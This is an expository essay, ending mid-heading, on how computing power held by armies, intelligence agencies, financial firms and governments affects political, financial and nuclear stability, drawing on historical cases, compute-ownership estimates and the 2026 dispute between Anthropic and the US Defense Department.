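# How computing power in the hands of armies, intelligence services, financial firms and political campaigns affects social stability before advanced AI

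## What does it mean to say that computing power destabilises a society?

Armies and intelligence services began using computers in the 1940s, and financial firms and political campaigns followed. These groups now use computers to watch for missiles, search intercepted messages, trade shares and choose which voters to visit. It is hard to say whether this has made societies less stable, partly because people mean different things by "stable".

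On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet missile attack reached the live warning screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and ten fighters took off in response, according to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). This computer fault brought a nuclear war nearer. In China, local police agencies buy more facial-recognition software after protests, and *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that these purchases reduce later unrest. That software worked as its buyers intended and helped to keep a government in office.

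The missile warning was destabilising in the ordinary sense because it made a catastrophe more likely, even though none followed. The Chinese cameras are harder to classify, because a country with fewer protests is by most measures more stable. Someone who thinks the government should go will still call the effect harmful, but harm is different from instability, and much of the argument about technology and power confuses the two.

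### Power and who holds it

Computing power means the machines, data and software that an organisation uses to store and search information, make predictions and act. The usual measure, operations per second, covers only the machines. A police force with modest computers and a complete register of residents may be able to do more to those residents than a university with a supercomputer.

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer people must agree before a consequential decision can go ahead. If software replaces the crew a commander needs to launch a missile, power has become more concentrated even though the commander's rank and budget are the same. Many writers use "concentration of power" more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, puts power, resources and the resulting inequality in a single category. One of the experts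 imagined the three largest AI companies gathering a critical mass of data and selling it to a government for surveillance. The companies would get richer and the government would need fewer people's agreement to act. It helps to distinguish these effects, because only the second is a concentration of power in the narrower sense.

Entrenchment means that those who already hold power grow stronger and become harder to remove. It can happen without concentration, since a government may become very hard to remove while still needing the cooperation of a million officials. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes entrenchment in terms of the control that governments and voters have over each other. Voters restrain a government because they can remove it, and a government can restrain voters, for instance by limiting what they may say. If the government has much better AI than the voters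 do, it can gain control at their expense.

Computing power destabilises a society when it makes war, financial crisis or political breakdown more likely, or harder to stop once begun. Near misses therefore count as evidence. Concentrated power alone does not count as destabilising because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026) argues, anyone who predicts catastrophe from it must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. The paper treats wide diffusion with the same caution, because powerful tools in many hands may be difficult to monitor.

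### Stability between states, in markets and in politics

In nuclear strategy, crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling set out the theory in 1960. According to *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013), he argued that a first nuclear strike could destroy weapons the other side would otherwise fire back, so the fear of an attack becomes a reason to attack. Schelling thought this fear could push two states into nuclear war once relations were already bad, though he did not think it was the only cause of such a war, or even necessarily the main one.

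By Acton's own definition, a crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to. Because beliefs count, a false warning from a computer can make a crisis less stable by changing what a government believes, even if no missile has moved.

Evidence on whether computers make nuclear war more likely has to come from near misses and from what governments do with their forces when they are afraid, because there are too few nuclear wars to compare. In August 1978, for example, two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast, and the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed the aircraft. Acton places such alerts, the firing of weapons (minutes) and the building of new ones (years) on a single timescale, because fear of a first strike can drive all three.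 Cold War analysts tried to calculate the incentives to strike first, but their models covered the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles and left out panic, bad advice and garbled messages, through which a faulty warning would do its damage.

In finance, the World Bank describes stability as the absence of episodes in which the whole system fails to function, together with resilience to stress. According to the European Central Bank's explainer *Spotlight on financial stability* (2016), financial stability means in everyday terms that people can use their bank accounts, businesses can make and receive payments, investors can keep trading and banks can borrow. All of this can continue while prices fall. Showing harm therefore takes evidence that trading seized up, that sound firms could not borrow, or that losses reached the wider economy, and not only that prices on an exchange swung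 violently for fifteen minutes. A crash that reverses by the afternoon is weaker evidence, though it may reveal a fault that would matter more in worse conditions.

Political stability is the hardest of the three to measure. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts civil wars, mass killings by states, and "adverse regime changes", meaning the collapse of central authority or a sharp move away from democracy. It identifies 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003, with new ones starting in only 1.9% of country-years (one country observed for one year). It excludes peaceful transitions to democracy, such as Spain's after Franco.

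These rules classify entrenchment oddly. A ruler who dismantles a democracy within three years will usually appear in the data as a case of instability, but if the same ruler then uses cameras and informers to stay in power for thirty years, those years appear as stable.

The World Bank's *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025) have a different weakness, which is that they rest on perceptions drawn from surveys and expert assessments. According to the World Bank's documentation, the political stability score includes orderly transfers of power, social unrest, government stability and political terror. A government that frightens its opponents off the streets could score better on unrest and worse on terror, and it would be hard to tell from the total what had happened. Better evidence of harm would be that coups, civil wars or democratic breakdowns became more common where governments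 or campaigns acquired a particular tool than in similar places where they did not.

### Quiet and fragility

A government can become harder to remove and more likely to end in violent collapse at the same time. The revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised both the governments that fell and the crowds. A plausible explanation is that people who disliked the regime hid their views, so everybody, including the dissidents, overestimated its support. Once a few people lost their fear, others followed quickly. From outside, a regime whose opponents hide their views looks much like one that people support.

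Surveillance could make a society more stable or less. It makes honest speech more dangerous, so people say even less of what they think. It also gives rulers some of the information that the East European governments lacked, and a ruler who sees trouble coming can make concessions or arrests in time.

The statistics don't support the strong version of this idea, that every calm dictatorship will eventually become unstable. In the data that Goldstone and colleagues assembled, full autocracies were among the most stable regimes, and full democracies were not significantly different from them. Compared with full autocracies, the odds of instability were about six times higher in partial autocracies and more than thirty times higher in partial democracies with bitterly polarised factions.

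But the pattern may not last. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the same model on more recent years and found that it performed relatively poorly. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, do not fully explain the poor performance. So hidden fragility is real in some countries, but researchers can't infer it from the absence of unrest alone. On present evidence, the Chinese cameras count as entrenching. It is unclear whether they are also destabilising, and Beraja and colleagues do not credit China's political stability mainly to AI.

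### How computers could do the damage

Several mechanisms recur in fields that otherwise have little in common. The simplest is a change in decision time, which is how long people have to check information and choose before they must act or a machine acts for them. According to one insider quoted by the National Security Archive, an American president in 1979 would have had between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. Faster machines can also lengthen decision time. Satellites that detected launches from Soviet territory gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning, far more than the older radars could.

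The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the idea of tight coupling after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He was interested in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts interact in ways that no designer expected and no operator can follow at the time. It is tightly coupled when its parts are linked so directly that a fault in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. AHRQ, the American agency for research on healthcare quality, explains coupling in terms of time. Once a tightly coupled process starts, it has to finish within a certain period, and nobody can pause it.

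People can manage a complex system if it has slack, because they have time to solve the problems that arise, and a tightly coupled system if it is simple, because they can foresee how it might fail. Perrow argued that when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures will eventually combine and spread through all of it, however careful its operators are. He called this a normal accident. The political scientist Scott Sagan has interpreted the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 this way.

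Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, did not classify the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011 as a "normal accident", because the company that ran the plant had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. He took a similar view of the 2008 financial crisis. Tight coupling let the failures spread, but people had not been trying hard to be safe, and banks had ignored years of warnings because they were making so much money. When a disaster involves computers, their fast links may likewise only have spread a failure that greed or neglect began.

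Perrow's remedy was to build systems from modules, so that a failure in one would not spread to the others. The American rule that separated commercial from investment banking from the 1930s to 1999 partly did this for finance. Perrow also argued that many independent producers spread wealth and power, while consolidation concentrates both and removes the barriers between parts. If he is right, concentrated power and instability can have a common cause. Some safety engineers think he underestimates what good design can prevent. The theory also does not predict how often normal accidents should occur, so a long safe record is only weak evidence against it.

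A feedback loop is a process whose output becomes its own input, as when falling prices trigger automatic sales that lower prices further. Beraja and colleagues describe a slower loop that takes years, in which a government buys software to control unrest, the contracts help firms develop better software, and that software strengthens the government. Other loops stabilise a system, as when investors who buy whenever prices drop slow a fall.

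Computers also leave some people knowing far more than others. A ruler with good predictions can track individuals, guess who is likely to protest, and target them with rewards and punishments, while those individuals learn almost nothing about the ruler. Traders and campaigns seek the same advantage over their rivals. Unequal information changes who wins, and it becomes destabilising when the losers reject the system, for example when investors abandon a market or voters stop accepting election results.

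Finally, predictions are sometimes wrong. A false positive flags something harmless, and a false negative misses a real threat. When the threat is rare, even a good system produces mostly false positives. The forecasting model of Goldstone and colleagues correctly classified a little over 80% of cases, both among countries heading for instability and among those that stayed calm. Suppose a model with exactly 80% accuracy in each group classifies 1,000 country-years, and instability begins in 19 of them (1.9%). The model will flag about 15 of those 19, but also about 196 of the 981 calm ones, so only about one in fourteen of its alarms will be real. That shortlist would be useful to a scholar, but the same accuracy would be disastrous if each alarm led to an arrest or an air strike.

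### Before advanced AI

Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work for which governments, armies and firms still need large numbers of people. The period before advanced AI is defined by that need, so it has no fixed end date. During this period, anyone who wants to rule, fight or trade on a large scale needs soldiers, clerks, engineers and police officers, who can refuse orders, leak documents or leave.

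That dependence is an unplanned safeguard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what might happen without it. Automated armies could make coups more likely, whether the plotters were foreign enemies, staff at the companies that built the systems, or leaders already in office. At the extreme, one country, company or person could gain almost all power in the world. Evidence from a period when institutions still needed human staff can't confirm or refute these forecasts.

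The boundary between the period before advanced AI and the period after it has become blurred. In late 2026 the best AI agents can often complete a programming job that would take a skilled engineer a day or longer, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics. Government offices are changing less dramatically, but Chinese police agencies that bought more facial recognition went on to hire fewer police. Institutions are likely to cross the boundary one at a time, and departments within them at different speeds. An army still needs people to repair its trucks and a tax office still needs officials, while some software teams may already be most of the way across.

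## Do computers shift power, or strengthen those who already have it?

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had helped design an early computer banking system for the Bank of America, thought the computer had been a conservative invention. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that American institutions had grown so large and complicated after the Second World War that they would soon have had to reform or start to fail, but the computer arrived "just in time" to save them almost unchanged (quoted in Stalder, 1999, *Computers as conservative technologies*).

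One of Weizenbaum's examples was air defence. According to *Computer power conserves power* (2021), a commentary on his book, he cited a memorandum to the US Navy in which the engineer Jay Forrester explained that people in a military organisation could not pass information to each other fast enough for modern air warfare. The armed forces could have let small units close to the fighting make more of the decisions, but computers allowed them to keep deciding at the centre. Weizenbaum thought much the same had happened to welfare. In a passage that appears in *In 1976, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote* (2007), he wrote that neighbourhoods might have run welfare using their own judgement, or that a negative income tax, which pays money to people on low incomes, might have replaced much of it. Computers kept the existing system workable, so nobody had to try either alternative.

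Weizenbaum told ben-Aaron (1985), in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*, that without computers, banks facing a flood of cheques around 1960 might have had to decentralise. He admitted that none of this had occurred to him while he was working on the Bank of America's system, because the technical problems were too much fun.

The argument is hard to test because nobody can observe an America without computers. The banks might have reorganised, or they might have just hired more clerks. It is also not obvious that the reforms would have been improvements. The United States had thousands of small local banks in 1930, and they failed in large numbers over the next three years. Weizenbaum's best evidence supports only the weaker claim that computers were often unnecessary, not that they prevented reforms. In the early years of business computing, managers often studied their firms closely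 to decide what a new computer should do, and found improvements that needed no computer. Many of them bought one anyway, for fashion or prestige.

If Weizenbaum was right, computers entrenched the institutions that bought them and made them more stable for a time. He thought some of them would otherwise have become unstable.

### Forty-two American cities

In *The Interests Served by Technological Reform*, Kraemer and Dutton (1979) tried to measure who gains when a government computerises. They compared five predictions about American city halls. The "bureaucratic" prediction was that professional managers would gain, because computers would help them monitor their subordinates. The "technocratic" prediction was that planners with technical skills would gain, because only they understood the machines. The "old-style" prediction was that elected mayors and councils would gain, because they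 had formal control and could use the data to win votes. The "pluralistic" prediction was that managers, planners and politicians would all gain, because no single group would control the computers. The "reinforcement" prediction was that whoever already ran the city would gain, so the winner would differ from place to place.

The researchers chose 42 cities that had more than 50,000 people and already used computers, and collected their data in 1976. Officials filled in questionnaires. Six investigators visited the cities, interviewed people, read records and wrote a history of computing's effects in each city. They then scored each type of official by whether it had gained influence, lost it or stayed the same. Two investigators normally covered each city, and when they disagreed they went back to the case history.

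In about 80% of the cities, computing had changed the influence of at least one type of official, but no type gained influence in most cities. Planners and managers each gained in about 27% of cities, mayors in 19% and department heads in 18%. Councils lost influence in 20% of cities and gained it in 5%, but the sample was small, so these figures represent about eight cities and two cities. The shifts were modest, partly because officials did not use the computers much. Each type of official made general use of data banks, which held facts about the city's people and economy, in only about 10% of cities.

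Planners, managers and mayors gained influence in different cities, so these figures fit the pluralistic prediction less well than they first appear to. If everyone had been sharing the benefits, all three should have gained together in the same cities. Kraemer and Dutton looked at how each city was governed and found that elected mayors tended to gain where they ran the administration, while professional managers tended to gain where the council hired them to run it. In larger cities, where departments already had more independence, influence moved from the manager to the planners and departments. The researchers therefore settled on "reinforcement politics", meaning that the people who control an organisation usually control its computers too, and use them to do more of what they already wanted to do.

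The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The investigators saw each city at one point in time, whereas power shifts over years. The people who scored the shifts also knew who ran each city, which may have influenced their judgement. And reinforcement theory can easily be made to fit cases that seem to contradict it. When planners gained power, Kraemer and Dutton could explain that federal grants and reporting rules had already made planning more important, but the planners might equally have gained it because they understood the computers.

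An earlier survey gave more support to the idea that computers strengthen managers. Dutton and Kraemer (1977), in *Technology and Urban Management*, sent questionnaires to 713 cities and counties and concluded that top managers gained control over staff, clients and elected officials when computers supplied them with more information. That study relied on what chief executives believed computers had done. The two results are compatible, because computers were more likely to serve managers where managers controlled computing decisions.

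Neither study shows whether the government as a whole became stronger relative to the public, which matters more for stability. Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, came closer by looking at what local governments chose to computerise. By 1975 almost every local government serving 50,000 people or more had computerised its accounting and revenue collection, while only about 20% had done something similar for libraries and parks. They also sorted 264 known applications by whether they served the public directly and by how much control they gave officials. Applications that served the public directly and gave officials little control made up 19% of the known applications and about 12% of those that governments had adopted.

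This does not necessarily mean that officials wanted control for its own sake. Accounts are easy to computerise and the savings come quickly. Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, also acknowledged that residents have traditionally wanted efficiency, basic services and law enforcement from local government.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond American cities. Kraemer and Dutton cite a 1977 study of the Soviet Union by Erik Hoffman, who expected Communist Party leaders to use information technology to pursue the goals they already had. Local governments built systems that matched their politics, fragmented in the United States and more centralised in Germany and Scandinavia.

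### Dependence that nobody planned

The claim that computers reinforce existing power assumes that the people in charge understand what they are using the computers for, which Weizenbaum (1972) doubted. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* described the huge programs on which governments and armies relied, including those that selected targets in Vietnam. Teams of programmers had patched these programs together over many years, and most of the programmers had left by the time anyone used them. No individual or small group understood how the programs worked, so officials were making decisions by rules that nobody could state. Users could not change the programs much, because large changes were likely to break them, or abandon them, because too many people depended on them.

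Gene Rochlin, a Berkeley scholar who studied how organisations run dangerous technologies safely, made this kind of dependence the theme of his 1997 book *Trapped in the Net*. His cases ranged from military command and air traffic control to supermarket checkouts. Organisations usually become dependent on computers without deciding to. They adopt a system because it is cheaper or faster, then get rid of the spare staff, paper records and manual skills that now look wasteful. If the system fails or they come to regret it, they can no longer work without it. Rochlin worried especially about expert operators, who keep a mental picture of everything that is going on. Someone who only supervises a machine may lose that picture, which they would need in an emergency.

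Dependence on computers makes it harder to say who gains power. A national database may give a minister more control over subordinates, but leave the minister unable to govern if it stops working. That gives unintended power to the people who supply and maintain the database, and to anyone who can break into it. Dependence also links entrenchment to instability, because a system without spare staff and paper records to fall back on is more tightly coupled. But dependence alone is not evidence of fragility. Cities depend just as heavily on electricity, and hospitals keep generators for when it fails.

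### Do spies, traders and internet companies run the same scheme?

In his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier called the giant networked computers of the time "Siren Servers". In an author interview on the site of the online shop Desertcart, he lists intelligence agencies, Silicon Valley companies and high finance, and calls their schemes "quite similar". He told Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online journal, that the servers' owners collect data on a huge scale so that they know more than anyone with a smaller computer. According to Lucas's review of the book, *Xanadu as Phalanstery*, the owners also keep the rewards and push the risks onto other people, for instance through licence agreements that nobody reads. Lucas thinks Lanier overstretches the concept when he applies it to political campaigns and states.

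Lucas has a point that spies, traders and internet companies share a method. They collect records about large numbers of people, who cannot see what happens to those records, and search them for patterns. But their power comes from different places. An intelligence agency has the backing of the state and can often compel a phone company to hand over records. An internet company keeps its users partly because their friends are there. A trading firm cannot compel anyone, and it may lose its advantage as soon as a rival gets a faster machine. Their errors also differ in severity, since a wrong match on a watch list may put an innocent person in jail, while a badly chosen advertisement wastes a little money.

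Lanier also suggests that all these schemes fail in the same way. Their statistical predictions capture patterns, not causes, so they work only until conditions change. One of his examples is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. But the fund's mistakes threatened other firms because it had borrowed so heavily. An internet company whose predictions were equally wrong would not necessarily endanger banks.

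Lanier said in *High tech peace will need a new kind of humanism*, his speech accepting the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade, that democratic governments are growing weaker relative to the companies that gather data, even though that data leaks into the computers of intelligence services. Non-democratic governments such as China's, he said, take control of their own clouds. If he is right, similar computers may entrench the government in one country and weaken it in another.

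### The case that computers spread power

Kraemer and Dutton studied city halls when few individuals could afford a computer, but some engineers were already trying to change that. Nelson's *Computer Lib / Dream Machines* attacked the "computer priesthood" of experts who hoarded their knowledge, and *Tools for Thought* describes dissenters who wanted computers to help everybody think and create. *Real-Time Politics* (Agre, 2002) tells the story of Lee Felsenstein, a Berkeley activist and engineer who has some claim to have invented the personal computer. Political movements relied on volunteers to take phone calls about events and pin notices to a board, but the volunteers kept burning out, so Felsenstein wanted a machine cheap enough to do the job.

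As computing became cheaper, ordinary people acquired tools that only governments and large companies had once had. Anyone with an internet connection can publish without owning a newspaper. A phone can encrypt a message so well that an agency that intercepts it cannot read it. The agency has to break into the phone or settle for knowing who contacted whom. In Ukraine, soldiers have destroyed tanks worth millions of dollars with drones that cost a few hundred. These tools strengthen small groups, but they do not always make society more stable, since a small group may want to start a war.

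Powerful organisations can buy cheap tools too. Ukraine and Russia were soon making small drones by the million, a scale few rebel groups could match. Owning a device also does not guarantee control over it. Future of the Internet pointed out that the makers of the Kindle, the TiVo and the iPhone could change how their products worked long after selling them, and that Apple vetted the programs iPhone owners could install. The largest computers are still controlled by a small number of organisations.

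Agre theorized that the internet amplifies existing forces. People use a new technology to pursue the goals they already have, in ways their institutions have taught them. The technology changes nothing by itself, but the forces it amplifies may change the institutions. Agre did not think equal access to a network would produce equal power. Anyone can put up a web page, but an established company or party starts with a reputation, money and contacts.

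This is close to reinforcement politics, and the two theories often make the same predictions. But reinforcement predicts that the existing structure of power will survive, while Agre left this open because institutions contain many forces that pull in different directions. For example, better opinion research helps both parties compete for voters in the middle, which makes elections closer, but it also helps a party that draws the district boundaries create safe seats. Agre thought the second effect had far outweighed the first in American congressional elections.

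The same is true of violent conflict. A diaspora can support its side in a civil war more effectively online, and human rights campaigners can more easily spread news of the atrocities that follow. To find out whether the internet made such wars worse, someone would have to weigh these effects against each other, and Agre doubted that anyone had enough information to do this for politics as a whole.

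His caution makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone can say afterwards that the internet amplified the opposition if a government fell, or the police if it survived. The theory is useful only when someone identifies the forces beforehand and works out who can make the most of the technology. Kraemer and Dutton's cities are a modest example, since knowing who ran a city hall helped somewhat to predict who would gain. The same reasoning suggests that, in whole countries, computers will help a government more if it has a capable police force, and an opposition more if it is organised.

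Agre also saw a danger in closer connections, because communities that communicate more can copy each other's worst ideas as well as their best. Appeal courts, for example, look for patterns in lower courts' decisions, but those patterns are informative only if the judges decided somewhat independently. When every lawyer searches the same databases, courts may agree only because everyone has read the same thing. Governments that constantly watch each other are also less likely to try different policies, so a mistake that would once have stayed in one country may appear in many.

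## Who holds the computing power now?

In the 1950s and 1960s, governments, especially the US government, bought most of the largest computers and often paid to develop them. The US Air Force began operating SAGE, its continental air defence network, in 1958. IBM built the network's computers, which weighed about 250 tons each and combined reports from many radars into a single picture. Their design was based on a machine developed at MIT under Jay Forrester. IBM also built a single code-breaking computer, called Harvest, for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and used the machine from 1962 to 1976.

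Nuclear weapons laboratories wanted fast machines to simulate explosions. Los Alamos, which had designed the first atomic bombs, received IBM's first Stretch computer in 1961 and the first Cray-1 in 1976. Large banks had to process millions of cheques, each needing very little arithmetic, so they bought many ordinary machines instead of one exceptionally fast one. Cloud companies later did the same on a much larger scale. Amazon began renting out computers in 2006, which let customers use thousands of machines for an afternoon without owning any.

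Government machines still lead the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. LineShine, at the national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen, came first in November at about 2.2 quintillion (million million million) calculations per second, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Machines at American national laboratories took the next three places. El Capitan, in second, belongs to Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons. On its own, this list could give the impression that little has changed since the 1960s.

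But the TOP500 leaves out most of the largest AI machines. Owners enter voluntarily, and a company gains little by interrupting paid work to run the test. The test also uses much more precise arithmetic than AI needs, so it favours machines built for scientific simulation. Only 27 of the 500 systems in the November list were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history, while technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres.

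### Companies overtake governments

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements, news reports and other public records for AI supercomputers. They counted a system if it used chips suited to AI and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading AI supercomputer at the time. In their data, companies owned less than 40% of the computing power in 2019, and governments and universities owned about 60%. By March 2025 companies owned about 80%, governments and universities owned about 15%, and the rest was in shared ownership.

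Governments had not cut back, but companies expanded faster. The best public machines became 1.9 times as powerful each year and the best company machines 2.7 times. At those rates, the ratio of company to government performance doubles about every two years. In March 2025, the AI company xAI's Colossus had hardware worth about $7 billion. El Capitan, which belongs to a US weapons laboratory, cost about $600 million and had 22% of Colossus's performance. Pilz and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better AI attracted users and investors, whose money paid for bigger machines. Weapons laboratories don't have this source of funding.

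The data covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, including about 43% of Meta's and none of Apple's. Companies probably still hold more of the total than governments do, because governments tend to publicise their machines more, so most of the missing ones are probably corporate. This reasoning works for research machines but not for spy agencies, which do not announce theirs.

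Counting chips instead of announcements partly solves the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how many AI chips the main manufacturers have sold, then uses financial reports and analysts' estimates to work out who bought them. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, with Google alone owning about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies owned 63% in early 2024, so ownership is becoming more concentrated among companies too.

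These newer figures have no separate category for governments. Epoch AI counts national laboratories in a remainder that also includes smaller cloud companies and ordinary businesses. That remainder, which excludes the five American companies, Chinese buyers and xAI, is only about a fifth of the total. It would probably include any secret American system built from Nvidia chips, because Nvidia reports its revenue whoever the customer is. So the American government is very unlikely to own a vast hidden stock of AI chips. It may own much other equipment that outsiders cannot count, such as ordinary processors and the special-purpose chips that suit code-breaking. Some of its secret computing is also included in the companies' share, since Amazon has run classified data centres for American intelligence agencies since 2014.

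China's share depends on what is counted. Pilz and colleagues grouped machines by location and found about 75% of total computing power in the United States and 15% in China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding chips smuggled past American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the smuggled chips amount to 660,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a unit of measurement), though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Including them would raise the Chinese share to roughly 9%. Chinese companies also rent computers abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts those too, and estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's supply. None of these figures measures how much the Chinese state controls.

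American AI companies rent computing power too. By the central estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to more computing power than any other AI developer at the end of 2025, but it owned very little of it. Anthropic also owned very little of the computing power it used. According to Epoch AI, the five best-equipped developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest was used by other cloud customers or for selecting what people see on social media. Governments can rent too, so a government that owns few machines may still have computing power, although somebody else can switch off the machines it rents.

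### What a computer can do for its owner

The effect of computing power depends on who uses it and where, as well as on how much they have. Google may own a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but it cannot arrest people or launch missiles. In 1979, NORAD computers far weaker than a modern phone displayed a false attack, and fighters took off in response. A trading firm's few racks of machines matter because they are next to a stock exchange.

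Legal authority and expertise matter as well as computing power. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while the NSA's large data centre in Utah reportedly draws about 65 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth as much. The comparison is crude because the NSA has other sites. Still, the NSA is better able to spy than OpenAI because it can require American companies to hand over foreigners' messages, and it employs linguists and mathematicians who know what to look for in them.

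*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how the growth of a country's AI power depends on chips, electricity, water, data and trained staff, and how these limit each other. Its model is a diagram of causes and effects, without estimated numbers, and measures AI power mainly in operations per second. The inputs take different lengths of time to acquire, so a country that buys chips quickly may wait years for the power stations or engineers it needs to use them.

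They also distinguish a country's AI power from its sovereignty, the share of that power it controls itself. An air force that flies foreign fighters may be strong, but it relies on another country to supply them. Similarly, a government that rents most of its computing could be powerful without being very sovereign. The distinction is useful, but the measure of power overstates the strength of countries that use their chips mostly to select advertisements.

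### Governments come to depend on suppliers

The American military once had great influence over the computer industry because it was such a large customer. In the early 1960s the armed forces and the space programme bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) points out that companies, by contrast, paid for most of the development of AI and built it for civilian uses. Bowne, a military lawyer, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they generally saw the Defense Department as an attractive customer despite its slow and rigid contracts, which suggests that red tape was a bigger obstacle than objections on principle to military work.

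The department also relies on companies for more ordinary computing. In 2019 it awarded Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and the department cancelled the contract in 2021. Its replacement, worth up to $9 billion in total, went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The department can choose among the four for each new project, but moving an existing system from one cloud to another is slow and expensive.

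Palantir, an American company that received early money from the CIA's investment fund, may be harder to replace. It makes software that links an organisation's separate databases so that staff can search them together. One product, the Maven Smart System, helps the military find targets, among other things. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to offer the system to thousands of users at five military commands (Albon, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). By September 2026 the system had over 100,000 users (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The department now also uses it for logistics and budgeting (Edwards, *Cameron Stanley*, 2026).

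The department's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems for analysing data, as Croxton reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). Rochlin thought organisations become dependent in much this way. Officers no longer have to copy data between incompatible programs, but if Palantir raised its prices or Maven failed, the department could not easily return to the old systems.

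Civilian agencies have made similar choices. Palantir's software helps American immigration officers find people to deport, and in 2023 the National Health Service in England awarded a group led by Palantir a £330 million contract to connect hospital data. Critics worry about how much personal information passes through one company's products. Palantir replies that its customers own and control the data and it only supplies software. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Palantir hoards data, but it doesn't address the worry about what governments can do with linked records. When agencies keep separate records, an official who wants to track somebody down may need help from several offices, and linking the records reduces the number of people who have to agree.

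### Who can refuse whom?

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on Project Maven, the military programme that led to the Maven Smart System. Google let its contract lapse, which may have delayed the Defense Department, but other companies took over the work.

A larger dispute broke out in early 2026, when the department wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already running on classified networks, would not give up its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own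 agreement with the department, which it said contained safeguards. Anthropic sued, and some early court rulings favored the company while others favored the government.

The department argued that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Commanders also need to know that their software will keep working during an operation, even if the supplier disapproves.

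Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that the law did not yet account for what AI can do with personal data. American agencies can buy location records that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company, and AI could combine such records into a profile of almost anyone. A company can also normally turn down a customer, and a customer who dislikes the terms can use another supplier.

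The department's argument is convincing for most military decisions, since a supplier that approved each operation would have a power no voter gave it. The argument is weaker for surveillance, where a use may be lawful only because nobody thought to forbid it. Legislators wrote much of the relevant law when reading through large amounts of data took many officials.

Losing the contract would have done Anthropic little damage, because it was worth up to $200 million, a small part of the company's revenue. The department could do far more damage by using its government authority to apply the label, which threatened to stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. But Trump allowed six months to phase Claude out, which suggests that the military could not replace it immediately.

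Suppliers may be freer to refuse a foreign government than their own. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. By then the unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. Microsoft's privacy promise to customers keeps it from looking at their content. This made it harder for the company to enforce its own rules, and is partly why it relied on the newspaper's reporting.

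The American government has leverage over other governments because it can decide who may buy the most advanced chips. Pilz and colleagues suggest that it could block sales to countries whose data centres threatened American dominance. Smuggling into China indicates that this control is incomplete, but smuggled chips cost more and come without the manufacturer's support.

When a supplier can refuse, one more party has to agree before a government acts, so power is less concentrated. But this is true only if the government cannot find another supplier. Google refused in 2018 and Anthropic in 2026, and each time a competitor was willing to do the work. If all the leading companies refused together, they could probably stop a government from doing something terrible, but they could also stop it from doing something most voters wanted.

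## Have computers made nuclear war more likely?

An officer looking at a missile warning has only minutes to respond. American warning computers produced several false alarms in 1979 and 1980, and a Soviet system produced another in 1983. None led to a launch, so people mostly argue about how close they came. Computers may also have raised the risk of war by helping armed forces find and hit each other's nuclear weapons.

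### From the sensor to the president

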